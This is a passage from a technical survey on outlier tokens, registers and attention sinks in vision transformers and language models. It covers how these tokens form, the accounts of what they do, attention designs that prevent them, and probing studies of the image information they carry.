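The candidates appear to suppress one another through attention. When the researchers removed the signal that the strongest candidate sends to the others, the others grew. They then blocked its signal to the other tokens but let it keep receiving signals. Its vector was unchanged after layer 9, shorter than normal after layer 10, and much shorter by layer 13. By then, the other candidates had grown and were suppressing it more strongly.

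Masking the outlier tokens one after another made other tokens become outliers in a roughly fixed order. This competition could explain why most plain patches keep an ordinary norm, since a few strong candidates would keep the others from becoming outliers. However, the experiments cover only one model in detail, and the competition does not explain how a patch becomes a candidate.

Darcet and colleagues found that outlier patches closely resemble their neighbours at the input. An MLP processes each token separately, so it could detect this resemblance only if earlier attention blocks had compared the patches. But patches of clear sky also vary little from pixel to pixel, and an MLP could detect that from a single token. The neighbour test doesn't show which property the MLP detects, because uniform patches usually have uniform neighbours.

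Artificial images could help test whether register neurons respond to redundancy or to flatness. One image might repeat the same detailed patch many times, so that every patch is redundant but none is flat. If register neurons became active on these patches, they would be responding to redundancy. Another image might place isolated flat patches among detailed ones. If the neurons became active on the flat patches, a simpler cue such as flatness would be enough to activate them.

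Another possible cue comes from vision-language models. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the image tokens that later develop massive activations in the language model are mostly those with the least in common with the rest of the image. Such tokens can still be redundant with their neighbours, since a patch of sky can match the sky around it but have little in common with the rest of the photograph. When the researchers shrank the vectors in a block covering about 10% of the image to a tenth of their size, the massive activation could move into that block. These activations form in the language model, after the vision transformer has finished, so the cue may not apply to outliers in the vision transformer itself.

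The stripes in DINOv2's map of outliers suggest that position may also play a part. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* tested only neurons, but it names attention layers and position encodings as other possible contributors. In October 2026, *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* still listed as unknown which circuit routes information into high-norm tokens and when that circuit forms during training.

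## Outlier tokens as a destination for unused attention

Register neurons and singular defects explain how a network produces an outlier token, but not how having one helps the network. A common answer is that outliers absorb attention that a head has no other use for. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a version of this idea as a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) developed the argument for both language models and vision transformers. Like Kim and colleagues, Bondarenko and colleagues wanted to store a network's internal values in fewer bits, in this case 8 per value.

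### The no-update argument

Suppose an attention head links the parts of a face. It has nothing useful to add to a patch of road, so its best output there would be a vector of zeros. The softmax makes the head's weights add up to 1, so the head can't give every token zero weight. But it can produce an output close to zero by giving nearly all its weight to a token whose value vector has a very small norm.

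Separating one token $s$ from the rest shows how this works:

$$o_i = a_{is}\,v_s + (1-a_{is})\,\tilde{o}_i$$

Here $\tilde{o}_i$ is the output the head would produce for token $i$ if $s$ did not exist. If $v_s$ is close to zero, the first term is negligible and the head's output is approximately $\tilde{o}_i$ multiplied by $1-a_{is}$. The head can therefore shrink its output for each token separately by increasing that token's attention to $s$.

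The control works only if $v_s$ is short. If it is a tenth as long as the other value vectors and gets 99% of the weight, the output is at most about 11% as long as an ordinary value vector. If $v_s$ is as long as the others, the output is nearly that long too, and the head has added something unrelated to the patch of road.

A head could instead spread its attention evenly so that the value vectors cancel, but this requires them to point in unrelated directions. Patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have a cosine similarity of about 0.30 with one another. If the value vectors were that similar, their average would still be about 55% as long as a single value vector.

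Concentrating the weight on $s$ requires a large lead in the scores that go into the softmax. A model with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel images has 197 tokens, including the CLS token. If $s$ leads 196 equal rivals by $L$, its weight is

$$a_{is} = \frac{e^L}{e^L + 196}$$

For $s$ to receive 99% of the weight, its lead must be $L = \ln(99 \times 196) \approx 9.9$. A lead of 5.3 gives $s$ as much weight as all the other tokens together, and each tenfold reduction in their weight requires increasing the lead by about 2.3. Reducing their weight to exactly zero would require an infinite lead. In a head with 64 coordinates, the softmax scores are dot products divided by 8, so a lead of 9.9 means that the dot product of query and key must be about 79 higher for $s$ than for any other token.

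The argument also suggests why plain patches take this role. In 2024, Sun and colleagues pointed out that language models place massive activations on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, where the model loses little by overwriting the content. Overwriting a patch of clear sky similarly loses little information.

### Why a high norm helps

Layer normalisation divides out a token's norm before the head computes its scores, so a high norm can't raise a score directly. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that this normalisation is why the outlier values have to be so large. A coordinate can dominate the normalised vector only if it was much larger than the others beforehand, so the preceding MLP has to produce a very large value.

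Their vision transformer has 384 coordinates per token. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 10 and the rest have a size of about 1. Ignoring the small effect of subtracting the mean, normalisation turns the 10 into about 8.9. A value of 50 becomes 18.2, already close to the upper limit of $\sqrt{384} \approx 19.6$. Raising the 50 to 359, the average maximum they measured in this model, increases the normalised value by only 7%.

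The need for a large score therefore explains values of 50 much better than values of 359. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the further growth to training. Because the softmax never outputs exactly zero, it always passes back a gradient that widens the gap between scores, so outliers should grow the longer a network trains. This is consistent with the giant DINOv2 model, which had no outliers during the first third of its training.

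A high norm also makes a token's direction harder to change. An update of norm 10 turns an average DINOv2 outlier by little more than 1 degree and an ordinary token by about 10 degrees. Over several blocks, ten such updates in the same direction could turn the outlier by at most 13 degrees, while the ordinary token could end up pointing almost anywhere. The outlier therefore still points in nearly the same direction when it reaches the heads in later layers.

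This benefit is less clear in the largest DINOv2 model. Its outliers share a direction that changes from layer to layer, so some blocks must add much more than 10 to an outlier.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose a benefit that arises only during training. Training sends error signals, or gradients, backwards through the network. If $g_i$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $i$, the gradient that reaches the value vector of a sink is

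$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_i a_{is}\, g_i$$

A token that receives attention from hundreds of others therefore collects gradients from all of them. Backpropagating through the normalisation shrinks these gradients roughly in proportion to the token's norm. At the average norms in the largest DINOv2 model, they would shrink about 7.5 times as much for an outlier as for an ordinary token. On this account, the high norm protects training from the sink's side effects and has little to do with the forward computation.

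To test this, Chen and colleagues trained language models with a modified rule that weakened the gradients reaching short value vectors. One version changed only the gradients and left the forward computation unchanged. The sinks largely remained, but the massive activations became much smaller. This is good evidence that gradients contribute to extreme values in language models. The formula for $\nabla_{v_s}$ also holds in a vision transformer, but they tested only language models and say it is unclear whether the mechanism extends to transformers that process images as well as text.

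### Short value vectors at outlier patches

If outliers absorb unused attention, their value vectors should be short. Bondarenko and colleagues first found this pattern in the language model BERT. More than 97% of its extreme values were at separator tokens, full stops and commas. One head put almost all its attention on these tokens, and their value vectors were short.

They then looked at a Small vision transformer (22 million parameters) trained on ImageNet. Most extreme activations in the output of layer 11 were on uninformative patches, such as background. A head in layer 12 gave most of its attention to the same patches, and the head's value vectors were clearly smaller there, on average, than elsewhere.

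The vision result is weaker than the BERT result. The values at outlier patches were not as close to zero, which Bondarenko and colleagues think may reflect the model's size or shorter training. They also counted any single coordinate more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier, so the tokens containing these outliers need not have unusually high norms.

Darcet and colleagues made a similar observation about high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP. They applied LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches, to the queries, keys and values of the model's attention. The maps based on queries and keys had spots in the background, but the map based on values was smooth even without registers. They concluded that the outliers seem to lie in the null space of the value projection, the set of vectors that the value matrix maps to zero. This is what the no-update argument predicts,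 but they judged the maps by eye and left further investigation for future work.

Strong attention alone doesn't show what a sink is for. Heads might attend to an outlier because it holds information that other tokens need. Fesser and colleagues therefore define a sink by attention alone, without assuming what it does. The survey by Su and colleagues also requires a sink to be uninformative, so its definition assumes part of the answer. A short value vector is better evidence that a sink passes on little information, because other tokens receive only its value vector multiplied by the attention weight.

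### Outlier tokens as a constant bias

In a related account, Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024 that massive activations let a head add nearly the same vector to every token, whatever the input. The first term, $a_{is}v_s$, then acts as an implicit bias, and $v_s$ doesn't have to be near zero.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the contribution from tokens with massive activations and the contribution from all other tokens. The contribution from the massive-activation tokens was nearly identical for every receiving token and very similar across texts. This is because a few huge coordinates determine almost the whole vector after normalisation, so the keys and values computed from it hardly depend on anything else in the token.

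Sun and colleagues changed the two largest massive activations in CLIP-Large, a vision transformer, at layer 13, where they first appear. Setting them to zero significantly lowered ImageNet accuracy, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

In the giant DINOv2 model with four registers, massive activations occur only in register 3 and no longer in patch tokens. Register 3 also receives most of the CLS token's attention in the last layer. It would be odd for one register to hold all the extreme values if the model needed all four to collect different information about the image.

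To test whether the registers' image-specific content matters, Sun and colleagues replaced every register after every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed:

| DINOv2 with registers | Original | Registers fixed to their averages |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Base | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| Large | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Giant | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The result was the same for MAE, whose extra token works like a register in one way of using the model. Fixing this token to its average value left the accuracy of the Base, Large and Huge versions unchanged to one decimal place. These results are strong evidence that classification doesn't depend on image information in the registers, though the registers may still contain some. The experiments didn't test segmentation or other dense tasks.

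The bias account and the null-space observation partly conflict. If OpenCLIP's value matrix maps the direction shared by all outliers to zero, it removes the constant part of the value vector. The remainder would come from differences between outliers, which can vary with the image. A constant bias requires the value matrix to preserve at least some of the shared direction. Both accounts could still be right for different models or heads.

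### Deleting and replacing outliers

Deleting the outliers from a trained model tests whether it needs them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* describes doing this in OpenCLIP-Base by setting the register neurons to zero at every token. Accuracy on zero-shot ImageNet classification, in which the model compares each image with the category names without further training, fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

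They then kept the neurons at zero but gave each head a fixed key $k'$ and value $v'$ in addition to those of the real tokens:

$$o_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\, v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The fixed vectors came from a test-time register. The researchers moved the outliers into this extra token, recorded its keys and values in every head, and averaged them over 1,000 images. With these averages used as biases, accuracy returned to 71.3%. No high-norm tokens appeared in any layer, and the attention maps were clean.

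Accuracy recovered while the neurons were still at zero, so the earlier drop must have come from the missing attention target, not from some other function of the neurons. The recovery also can't depend on anything the outliers store about a particular image, because $k'$ and $v'$ are the same for every image. This is the most direct evidence for the bias account in a vision transformer, though it covers one model and one measure.

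The same kind of replacement works in language models, where deletion is even more damaging. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests dropped from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they used average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect.

A large loss after deleting the outliers shows only that the trained model relies on them. During training, the other weights adapted to having a sink for unused attention, so without it the attention heads can no longer reduce their output. A model that never had outliers might perform just as well.

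*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* also tested whether one token could replace the four trained registers in DINOv2-Large. At each coordinate, this token took the value from whichever register had the largest magnitude there. Its contribution to the other tokens through attention had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the contribution of the four registers.

At that angle, the update from the constructed token can account for about 70% of the squared norm of the original update. Holding large values therefore seems to be the registers' main role in attention, as the researchers suggest. The remaining 30% may reflect other functions, though some of it may arise because the constructed token was a crude combination.

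Test-time registers are even easier to merge. The researchers divided the activations of DINOv2-Large's register neurons among up to five added tokens. In the last attention layer, the resulting update had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with the update from a single token. A classifier trained on the added token reached nearly the same accuracy whether the token was initialized with zeros, random numbers or the average patch.

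Setting $v'$ to zero in OpenCLIP while keeping $k'$ could separate the no-update argument from the bias account. If accuracy stayed at 71.3%, the outlier would only need to absorb attention, but if it fell, the constant vector itself would matter. Neither this study nor the one by Sun and colleagues reports this test.

### Attention designs that prevent outliers

If networks develop outliers because the softmax can't produce zeros, giving heads another way to do nothing should prevent them. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two such designs by training models from scratch. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off everything outside the range from 0 to 1:

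$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big), \qquad \zeta \ge 1,\; \gamma \le 0$$

With a negative $\gamma$, small weights become exactly zero. In a small version of BERT, values of $\gamma$ between $-2/T$ and $-4/T$ worked well for sequences of different lengths $T$. For 197 tokens, $\gamma = -2/T$ removes every weight below about 1%. Evenly spread attention gives each token only 0.5%, so the head can output exactly zero even when all the scores are equal. With the ordinary softmax, one score must exceed the others by 9.9 for the output to get near zero.

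In an experiment with BERT-Base, clipping the softmax reduced outliers only when it let attention weights reach exactly 0. The average largest activation was 735 with the ordinary softmax, 741 when clipping let weights reach exactly 1 but not 0, and 20 when it let them reach exactly 0.

Gated attention keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small learned layer computes from the receiving token. This explicitly scales the head's output, as the factor $1-a_{is}$ does implicitly with a sink. Each gate adds one parameter per coordinate of the head, plus one.

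Both designs worked in the Small vision transformer. The table gives averages over two training runs. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a distribution.

| Attention | Accuracy | Largest value | Kurtosis | Accuracy in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| Gated attention | 81.01% | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82% |

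The largest values fell by a factor of four to five without any loss of accuracy, so this vision transformer didn't need extreme values to classify images well. The study doesn't report token norms, so it's unclear whether outlier tokens disappeared or only had smaller norms. The model is also far smaller than the DINOv2 models with outliers.

Clipped softmax failed in one case, the 125-million-parameter language model OPT. It reduced the largest activation from 340 to 63 but raised the kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728 and worsened the model's predictions. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure. Gated attention worked in the same model.

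Sun and colleagues tried an explicit bias instead. In 2024, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, with a learned $k'$ and $v'$ in every head. The model performed as well as the ordinary version and had no massive activations. They also tried three simpler changes, none of which prevented massive activations:

- Fixing both $k'$ and $v'$ at zero.
- Adding a learned $v'$ to the output without including it in the softmax.
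- Adding a learned coordinate to the queries and keys.

These failures help show that a head needs both a suitable value vector and a key that its queries can learn to match. Only the successful design provides both. An added entry with a key and value of zero always has a score of 0, so the head can give it 99% of the weight only by pushing the scores of the 197 real tokens down to about −9.9. Adding $v'$ outside the softmax provides a constant bias but doesn't let the head reduce the weight on the other tokens. The extra coordinate changes the scores but adds no new token to attend to.

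Gates prevent massive activations in many models without adding a constant vector, so massive activations seem to matter more for letting attention heads reduce their output than for supplying a constant bias. The evidence isn't conclusive, since bias terms in other layers could provide the constant.

### Sinks without massive activations

The no-update argument is a better explanation of why a head needs a sink than of why the sink needs a high norm. Recent experiments on language models separate sinks from high norms. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues (not the group behind the 2024 study) also varied the normalisation and attention of their 7-billion-parameter models. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are among the heads.

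| Change to the model | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra normalisation, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, computed from the current token | 6.4% | 186 |
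| One gate for all heads, computed from the current token | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Changing the normalisation removed most of the extreme values but left the sinks in place. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations, at least in these models. All versions in the table predicted text about equally well.

The gate results support the idea that a sink lets each head adjust the strength of its output for each token. A gate is a poor substitute for a sink if it can't respond to the current token or if all heads share it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes similar results by Qiu and colleagues in another language model. Giving each head its own gate cut the attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A gate shared across heads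 also reduced the activations, but 30.1% of the attention still went to the first token.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which the model should do nothing unless a trigger appears. It proves that a one-layer softmax model can approach zero error only by giving nearly all its attention to a fixed sink token whenever there is no trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must do so at some position. Attention that uses ReLU instead of softmax doesn't need a sink, because ReLU can output zero for every token. The proof concerns attention weights, so it doesn't imply that the sink has a high norm.

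Ordinary tokens can still serve as sinks even when a model has an explicit alternative. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) points out that the first token in the language model DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention, although the model has a learned sink parameter. The paper warns that ordinary tokens may also absorb spare attention in models with gates.

None of these language-model experiments included a vision transformer, and the two kinds of model differ in a way that could matter. A language model has a natural sink in its first token, which every later token can attend to and which often carries little meaning. The closest equivalent in a vision transformer is the CLS token, but its final state has to represent the whole image, so overwriting it would lose needed information. Using a plain patch as the sink may lose less.

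Sinks can form without extreme values, which could also explain why some vision transformers have no outlier tokens. The original DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models use the same softmax as models with outliers, so they should have the same need to dispose of unused attention. They may use sinks with ordinary norms, including the CLS token, which Fesser and colleagues found to be the main sink in the early layers of three larger models. Measuring attention weights and value vectors together in DINO would test this. If its heads regularly give most of their attention to tokens with short value vectors, the no-update argument would apply to DINO even without outliers. If they don't, DINO must either have another way to leave a token unchanged or rarely need to.

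## What image information outlier tokens carry

A token can absorb unused attention and still hold information about the image, so research on attention sinks does not settle what an outlier's vector contains. Two groups studied the giant DINOv2 model and reached nearly opposite views. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues concluded that outliers lose the content of their own patches and store information about the whole image. A year later, Wang and colleagues replied that outliers mostly contain no local or global information about the input.

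### Probes for position, pixels and class

Darcet and colleagues trained two linear probes on the patch tokens, one to predict each patch's position in the grid and one to reconstruct its pixels.

| Test | Ordinary tokens | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Position correct | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Mean distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 |

The outliers did worse on every measure, but their positions were still predicted better than chance, so some local information remains. Random guessing on a grid of 256 or more positions would be right at most 0.4% of the time. Wrong guesses are off by an average of about 1.4 patches for ordinary tokens and 6.6 for outliers (the mean distance divided by the share of wrong answers). Some outliers seem to keep a readable position while others keep almost none, since a slight loss of precision in every outlier's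 position would not produce this pattern.

The pixel result is surprising because outliers mostly lie on plain patches. A patch of clear sky is nearly a single colour, so it should be easy to reconstruct.

These probes may exaggerate the loss, though. Ordinary tokens make up about 98% of all patches, so a probe trained on both kinds of token mostly learns to read ordinary ones. If outliers encode position along different directions, the probe would miss much of it. A probe trained only on outliers would give a fairer estimate.

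To test how well a token predicts image class, Darcet and colleagues trained a classifier on a single token drawn from each image, either an outlier or an ordinary patch token. Outlier tokens gave higher accuracy on all 14 datasets tested. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for eight of them.

| Dataset | CLS token | Outlier | Ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
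| Places205 (scenes) | 66.4 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Aircraft | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Cars | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| DTD (textures) | 85.2 | 84.9 | 63.1 |
| SUN (scenes) | 78.6 | 78.5 | 37.7 |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 96.9 | 97.6 | 73.2 |

An outlier token usually lies on background, and a patch of sky doesn't reveal an aircraft's type, so that information must have reached the token from other patches through attention. The Aircraft and Cars results are therefore good evidence that outliers contain image-wide information.

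The small advantage on ImageNet is harder to explain. When Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the test on the same model in 2026, the outliers scored almost the same as before (68.3%), but the ordinary tokens scored only 50.0%. Their classifiers were trained on 200,000 images, whereas ImageNet has more than 1.2 million. An ordinary token mixes class information with the content of its own patch, so a classifier may need many examples to separate the two. That would also explain why ordinary tokens do badly on small, specialised datasets such as Aircraft. But the two studies differ in other ways, and the CLS token's score also fell, from 86.0% to 81.6%.

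### Later probes, including results that do not fit

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports a much higher score for outliers in DINOv2-Large. On ImageNet, an outlier scored 84.5%, compared with 73.3% for a patch at the centre of the image and 85.6% for the CLS token. The outlier is about 1 point below the CLS token in the Large model and 17 points below it in the giant one. Nobody has explained this difference. The last layer of DINOv2-Large shrinks the outliers, which may make the informative part of the vector easier to read.

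Baxevanakis and colleagues tested six models. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary tokens first and for the top 2% by norm second.

| Model | Position correct | Mean distance | Pixel error | Class correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 0.67 / 7.41 | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-Base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 3.87 / 6.38 | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 4.29 / 3.88 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
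| DINOv2-Small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 1.07 / 1.27 | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin-Small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 2.67 / 2.59 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
| PVT-v2 (25.4 million parameters) | 37.8% / 100% | 1.21 / 0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The 2023 result holds for the giant DINOv2. It also holds for OpenCLIP-Base and DeiT-III-Medium on pixel and class information, but not clearly on position. DINOv2-Small has no outliers at its output and serves as a comparison.

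In OpenCLIP-Base, the probe predicts the exact position correctly slightly more often for outliers, but its average error is larger than the 5.35 patches it would get by always predicting the centre of the image. A probe could get this result without reading any position from the token, by detecting that the token is an outlier and predicting the position where outliers are most common. With 196 positions and 2% outliers, there are about 3.9 outliers per image, so always predicting the same position would be right for 8.2% of outliers if that position held one in about 32% of images. This is plausible, since some positions in DINOv2 hold outliers in more than 20% of images.

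The same shortcut might explain the perfect score in PVT-v2. Its output grid has only 49 positions, so the top 2% is 0.98 tokens per image. If the highest norm almost always occurs in the same corner, predicting its position is trivial. Baxevanakis and colleagues instead point to the model's overlapping patches and small convolutions, which preserve spatial arrangement throughout the network. But those features affect every token, and the score for ordinary tokens was only 37.8%. Counting how often each position holds a high-norm token would show how much of the 100% comes from the token's content.

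The pixel result is reversed in Swin-Small, and its high-norm tokens predict the class slightly better than the others. These tokens cover connected regions that can belong to a single object. A token on a dog can help identify the dog without containing any information from elsewhere in the image, so class accuracy is weak evidence of global information in this model. Both hierarchical models have larger pixel errors, probably because each output token covers 32 by 32 pixels, which makes the target larger.

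### Do near-identical directions leave room for information?

Wang and colleagues objected that outlier tokens "primarily contain no input information". They inferred this without probes, from the angle between the average outliers of two images, which is only 5.5 degrees in the giant DINOv2. The inference does not follow, because the size of a component does not determine how much information it can carry.

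An outlier $x$ can be written as a sum of three parts:

$$x = m + u + e$$

Here $m$ is the same for all outliers in all images, $u$ is the same for all outliers in one image, and $e$ is specific to one token. Suppose these parts are at right angles to one another and the $u$ parts of different images are too. If $\delta$ is the angle between an image's average outlier and the common direction $m$, then

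$$\cos 5.5^\circ = \cos^2\delta, \qquad \delta \approx 3.9^\circ$$

For an outlier token with a norm of 434, the image-specific part has a norm of about $434 \times \sin 3.9^\circ \approx 30$, roughly half the average norm of an ordinary token (57.6). It is small only relative to the much larger part that all outliers share.

A linear probe can ignore the shared part completely. If its weight vector $w$ is at right angles to $m$, its score is

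$$w \cdot x = w \cdot u + w \cdot e$$

and the size of $m$ has no effect. The only interference comes from $e$, whose size follows from the angle of 3.1 degrees between outliers in the same image. The same calculation for ordinary tokens uses their average angle of 72.8 degrees.

| Part of the vector | Norm in an outlier | Norm in an ordinary token |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all outliers | 433 | – |
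| Common to the tokens of one image | 29 | at most 31 |
| Specific to one token | 17 | 48 |

The value of 31 is an upper limit because it includes anything that ordinary tokens share across images. An outlier therefore contains about as much image-specific content as an ordinary token, but only about a third as much patch-specific content. This matches the probe results, where position and pixels are harder to read from an outlier, while whole-image properties are easier to read because less local content interferes with them.

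These are averages, and a few unusual images could inflate the 5.5 degrees. Outliers also tend to lie on plain patches that look alike, which would make their patch-specific part smaller even if they kept all their local content. The angles don't reveal what information $u$ contains, but the class probes indicate that in the giant DINOv2 it includes something related to class. Wang and colleagues are right that about 99.5% of an outlier's squared norm is the same in every image, but a classifier can still predict the class using the remaining 0.5%.

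### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information is readable, but the network may never use it. The evidence suggests that the network doesn't need the image-specific content of outliers for classification. OpenCLIP-Base recovered its full accuracy when fixed attention biases, the same for every image, replaced its outliers.

Registers similarly provide little class information beyond what the other tokens already contain. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained classifiers on the CLS token and the average patch token of DINOv2, with and without the four registers as extra input. Adding the registers changed accuracy from 82.28% to 82.12% in the Small model, from 85.07% to 84.92% in Base and from 86.62% to 86.74% in Large.

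Outlier tokens could hold global information as a by-product of attention. Every attention block adds a mixture of other tokens' values to each token, including the outliers. A token that has lost most of its local content would then hold mainly this mixture, whether or not any later block uses it. This explanation doesn't require training to reward the network for using outliers as storage.

The alternative, proposed in 2023, is that the network stores information in outliers and retrieves it later. Researchers could test this directly by swapping $u$ between two images while leaving $m$ unchanged. If the network uses the stored information, its output for each image should shift towards its output for the other image. Replacing the whole outlier or setting it to zero is a poor substitute because it also removes $m$, the large constant part on which attention depends.

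### Moving outliers onto written text

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* provides the clearest causal evidence on local information. In its typographic-attack experiment, moving outliers onto misleading text cut the attack's success rate on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. The test set had about 1,000 images covering 100 kinds of object. For each image, the researchers used text-recognition software to find the largest area of text and turned the patches there into outliers. They then checked whether CLIP's image vector was closer to the true label or the misleading one.

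For comparison, filling the text area with its own average colour, which alters about 10% of the input, gave a success rate of 7.6%. Turning a patch into an outlier therefore hides its content from CLIP about as well as deleting the pixels.

This rules out one version of the storage idea, as the researchers also conclude. In that version, the network moves a patch's local content to other tokens before reusing the patch. If it did so reliably, the misleading word would still have affected the answer. But the network normally reuses plain patches, and it might treat a patch of text differently if it selected one itself.

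The outlier's own vector may still contain the text. Each block adds to the residual stream, so the old content can remain until a later block cancels it. Layer normalisation then divides that content by a much larger number. In the giant DINOv2, an average increase in norm from 57.6 to 434 would make any remaining local content about 7.5 times smaller in the next block's input. The experiment shows that the rest of the network can no longer use the text, but it would give the same result whether the text was gone or only too small to use.

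### Sparse autoencoders and the scope of a feature

Probes can only test for properties that a researcher thinks of in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for recurring components without labels, by rewriting each token $v$ as a sum of a few features $d_j$ from a large learned dictionary of directions:

$$\hat v = b + \sum_j \phi_j(v)\, d_j$$

The activation $\phi_j(v)$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present, and it is zero for nearly all features. Training makes $\hat v$ as close to $v$ as possible. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents, usually from the images or patches that activate it most.

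In 2026, *Beyond Semantics* applied this method to three CLIP models, with dictionaries of 24,576 or 32,768 features and an average of 30 active features per token. Instead of naming the features, the study measured how far each one depends on the surroundings of a patch:

1. Find the five images that activate the feature most.
2. Cut two crops from each image, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches then appear in both crops with identical pixels.
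3. Map the feature's activity over the shared patches in each crop, and measure how far the activity would have to move to turn one map into the other.
4. Average this distance over the five images and divide it by the diagonal of the shared area.

A feature that responds to fur should stay active on the same fur after a small change in context, and so get a low score. The researchers interpret features with high scores as global in scope, because such a change moves their activity to other patches. The table gives the average activation of each group of features.

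| Model | Features | Ordinary tokens | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Base | High score | 1.66 | 83.45 |
| | Low score | 31.51 | 10.39 |
| CLIP-Large | High score | 2.69 | 171.55 |
| | Low score | 52.44 | 25.40 |
| CLIP-Large, 336-pixel images | High score | 8.94 | 173.65 |
| | Low score | 50.89 | 89.31 |

High-scoring features dominate the outliers, but this does not show that outliers contain global information. The study also found that outliers move to different patches when the crop shifts. A feature that only marked tokens as outliers would move with them and score highly, so even outliers with no image information would produce this table. The score is good evidence only that context affects which tokens become outliers.

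The removal experiments are more informative. The study subtracted one group of features from every patch token and then trained new linear probes.

| Model and task | All features | High-score features removed | Low-score features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Base, ImageNet | 74.82% | 75.54% | 64.86% |
| CLIP-Large, ImageNet | 80.82% | 81.28% | 78.30% |
| CLIP-Large 336, ImageNet | 80.69% | 82.11% | 82.89% |
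| CLIP-Base, segmentation (mIoU) | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
| CLIP-Large, segmentation (mIoU) | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| CLIP-Large 336, segmentation (mIoU) | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

Removing the features that dominate outliers slightly improved classification in all three models, so the class can be predicted from the average patch token without them. Segmentation depends heavily on the low-scoring features, which fits their description as local.

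CLIP-Large still reached 78.3% on ImageNet with the low-scoring features subtracted. The remaining class information may be in the high-scoring features, in what the autoencoder failed to reproduce, or in both. Subtraction leaves this unreproduced part in the tokens, and it accounts for 17.6% of the variation across tokens in this model.

The appendix extends the analysis to DINOv2, DeiT-III and SigLIP 2. For DINOv2-Base, the study set an outlier cutoff of 100 at layer 11 of 12, whereas earlier work had found no outliers at the model's output. These observations can both be correct if the last layer shrinks the outliers, as it does in DINOv2-Large. The autoencoder reproduced the supposed outliers in DINOv2-Base almost perfectly with about 7 features each, compared with 29 for the average token, as one would expect if a shared direction dominates the outlier tokens. But in the giant model,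 outliers used about as many features as other tokens did.

### The texture-sink claim

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) instead propose that outliers are a "texture sink", which collects texture and background so that these interfere less with object recognition. For evidence, they trained separate autoencoders on outliers and registers, found the nine patches that most activated each feature, and had the vision-language model Gemma 3 describe them. The descriptions for outliers mostly mentioned background and texture.

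The captions are a serious weakness because they describe a patch's pixels, not what its token encodes. Outliers normally form on plain background, so a caption of the patch would mention background even if the token encoded only the type of aircraft elsewhere in the photograph. The 2023 probing results suggest that outlier tokens can differ from their patches in this way.

It is also doubtful that the study examined outliers, since it took the top 2.37% of tokens by norm at layer 8 of DINOv2-Small, a model in which researchers have found no outliers. Those researchers looked at the model's output, though, and an earlier layer can look different, as in DINOv2-Base. A histogram of norms at layer 8 would show whether the tokens were outliers.

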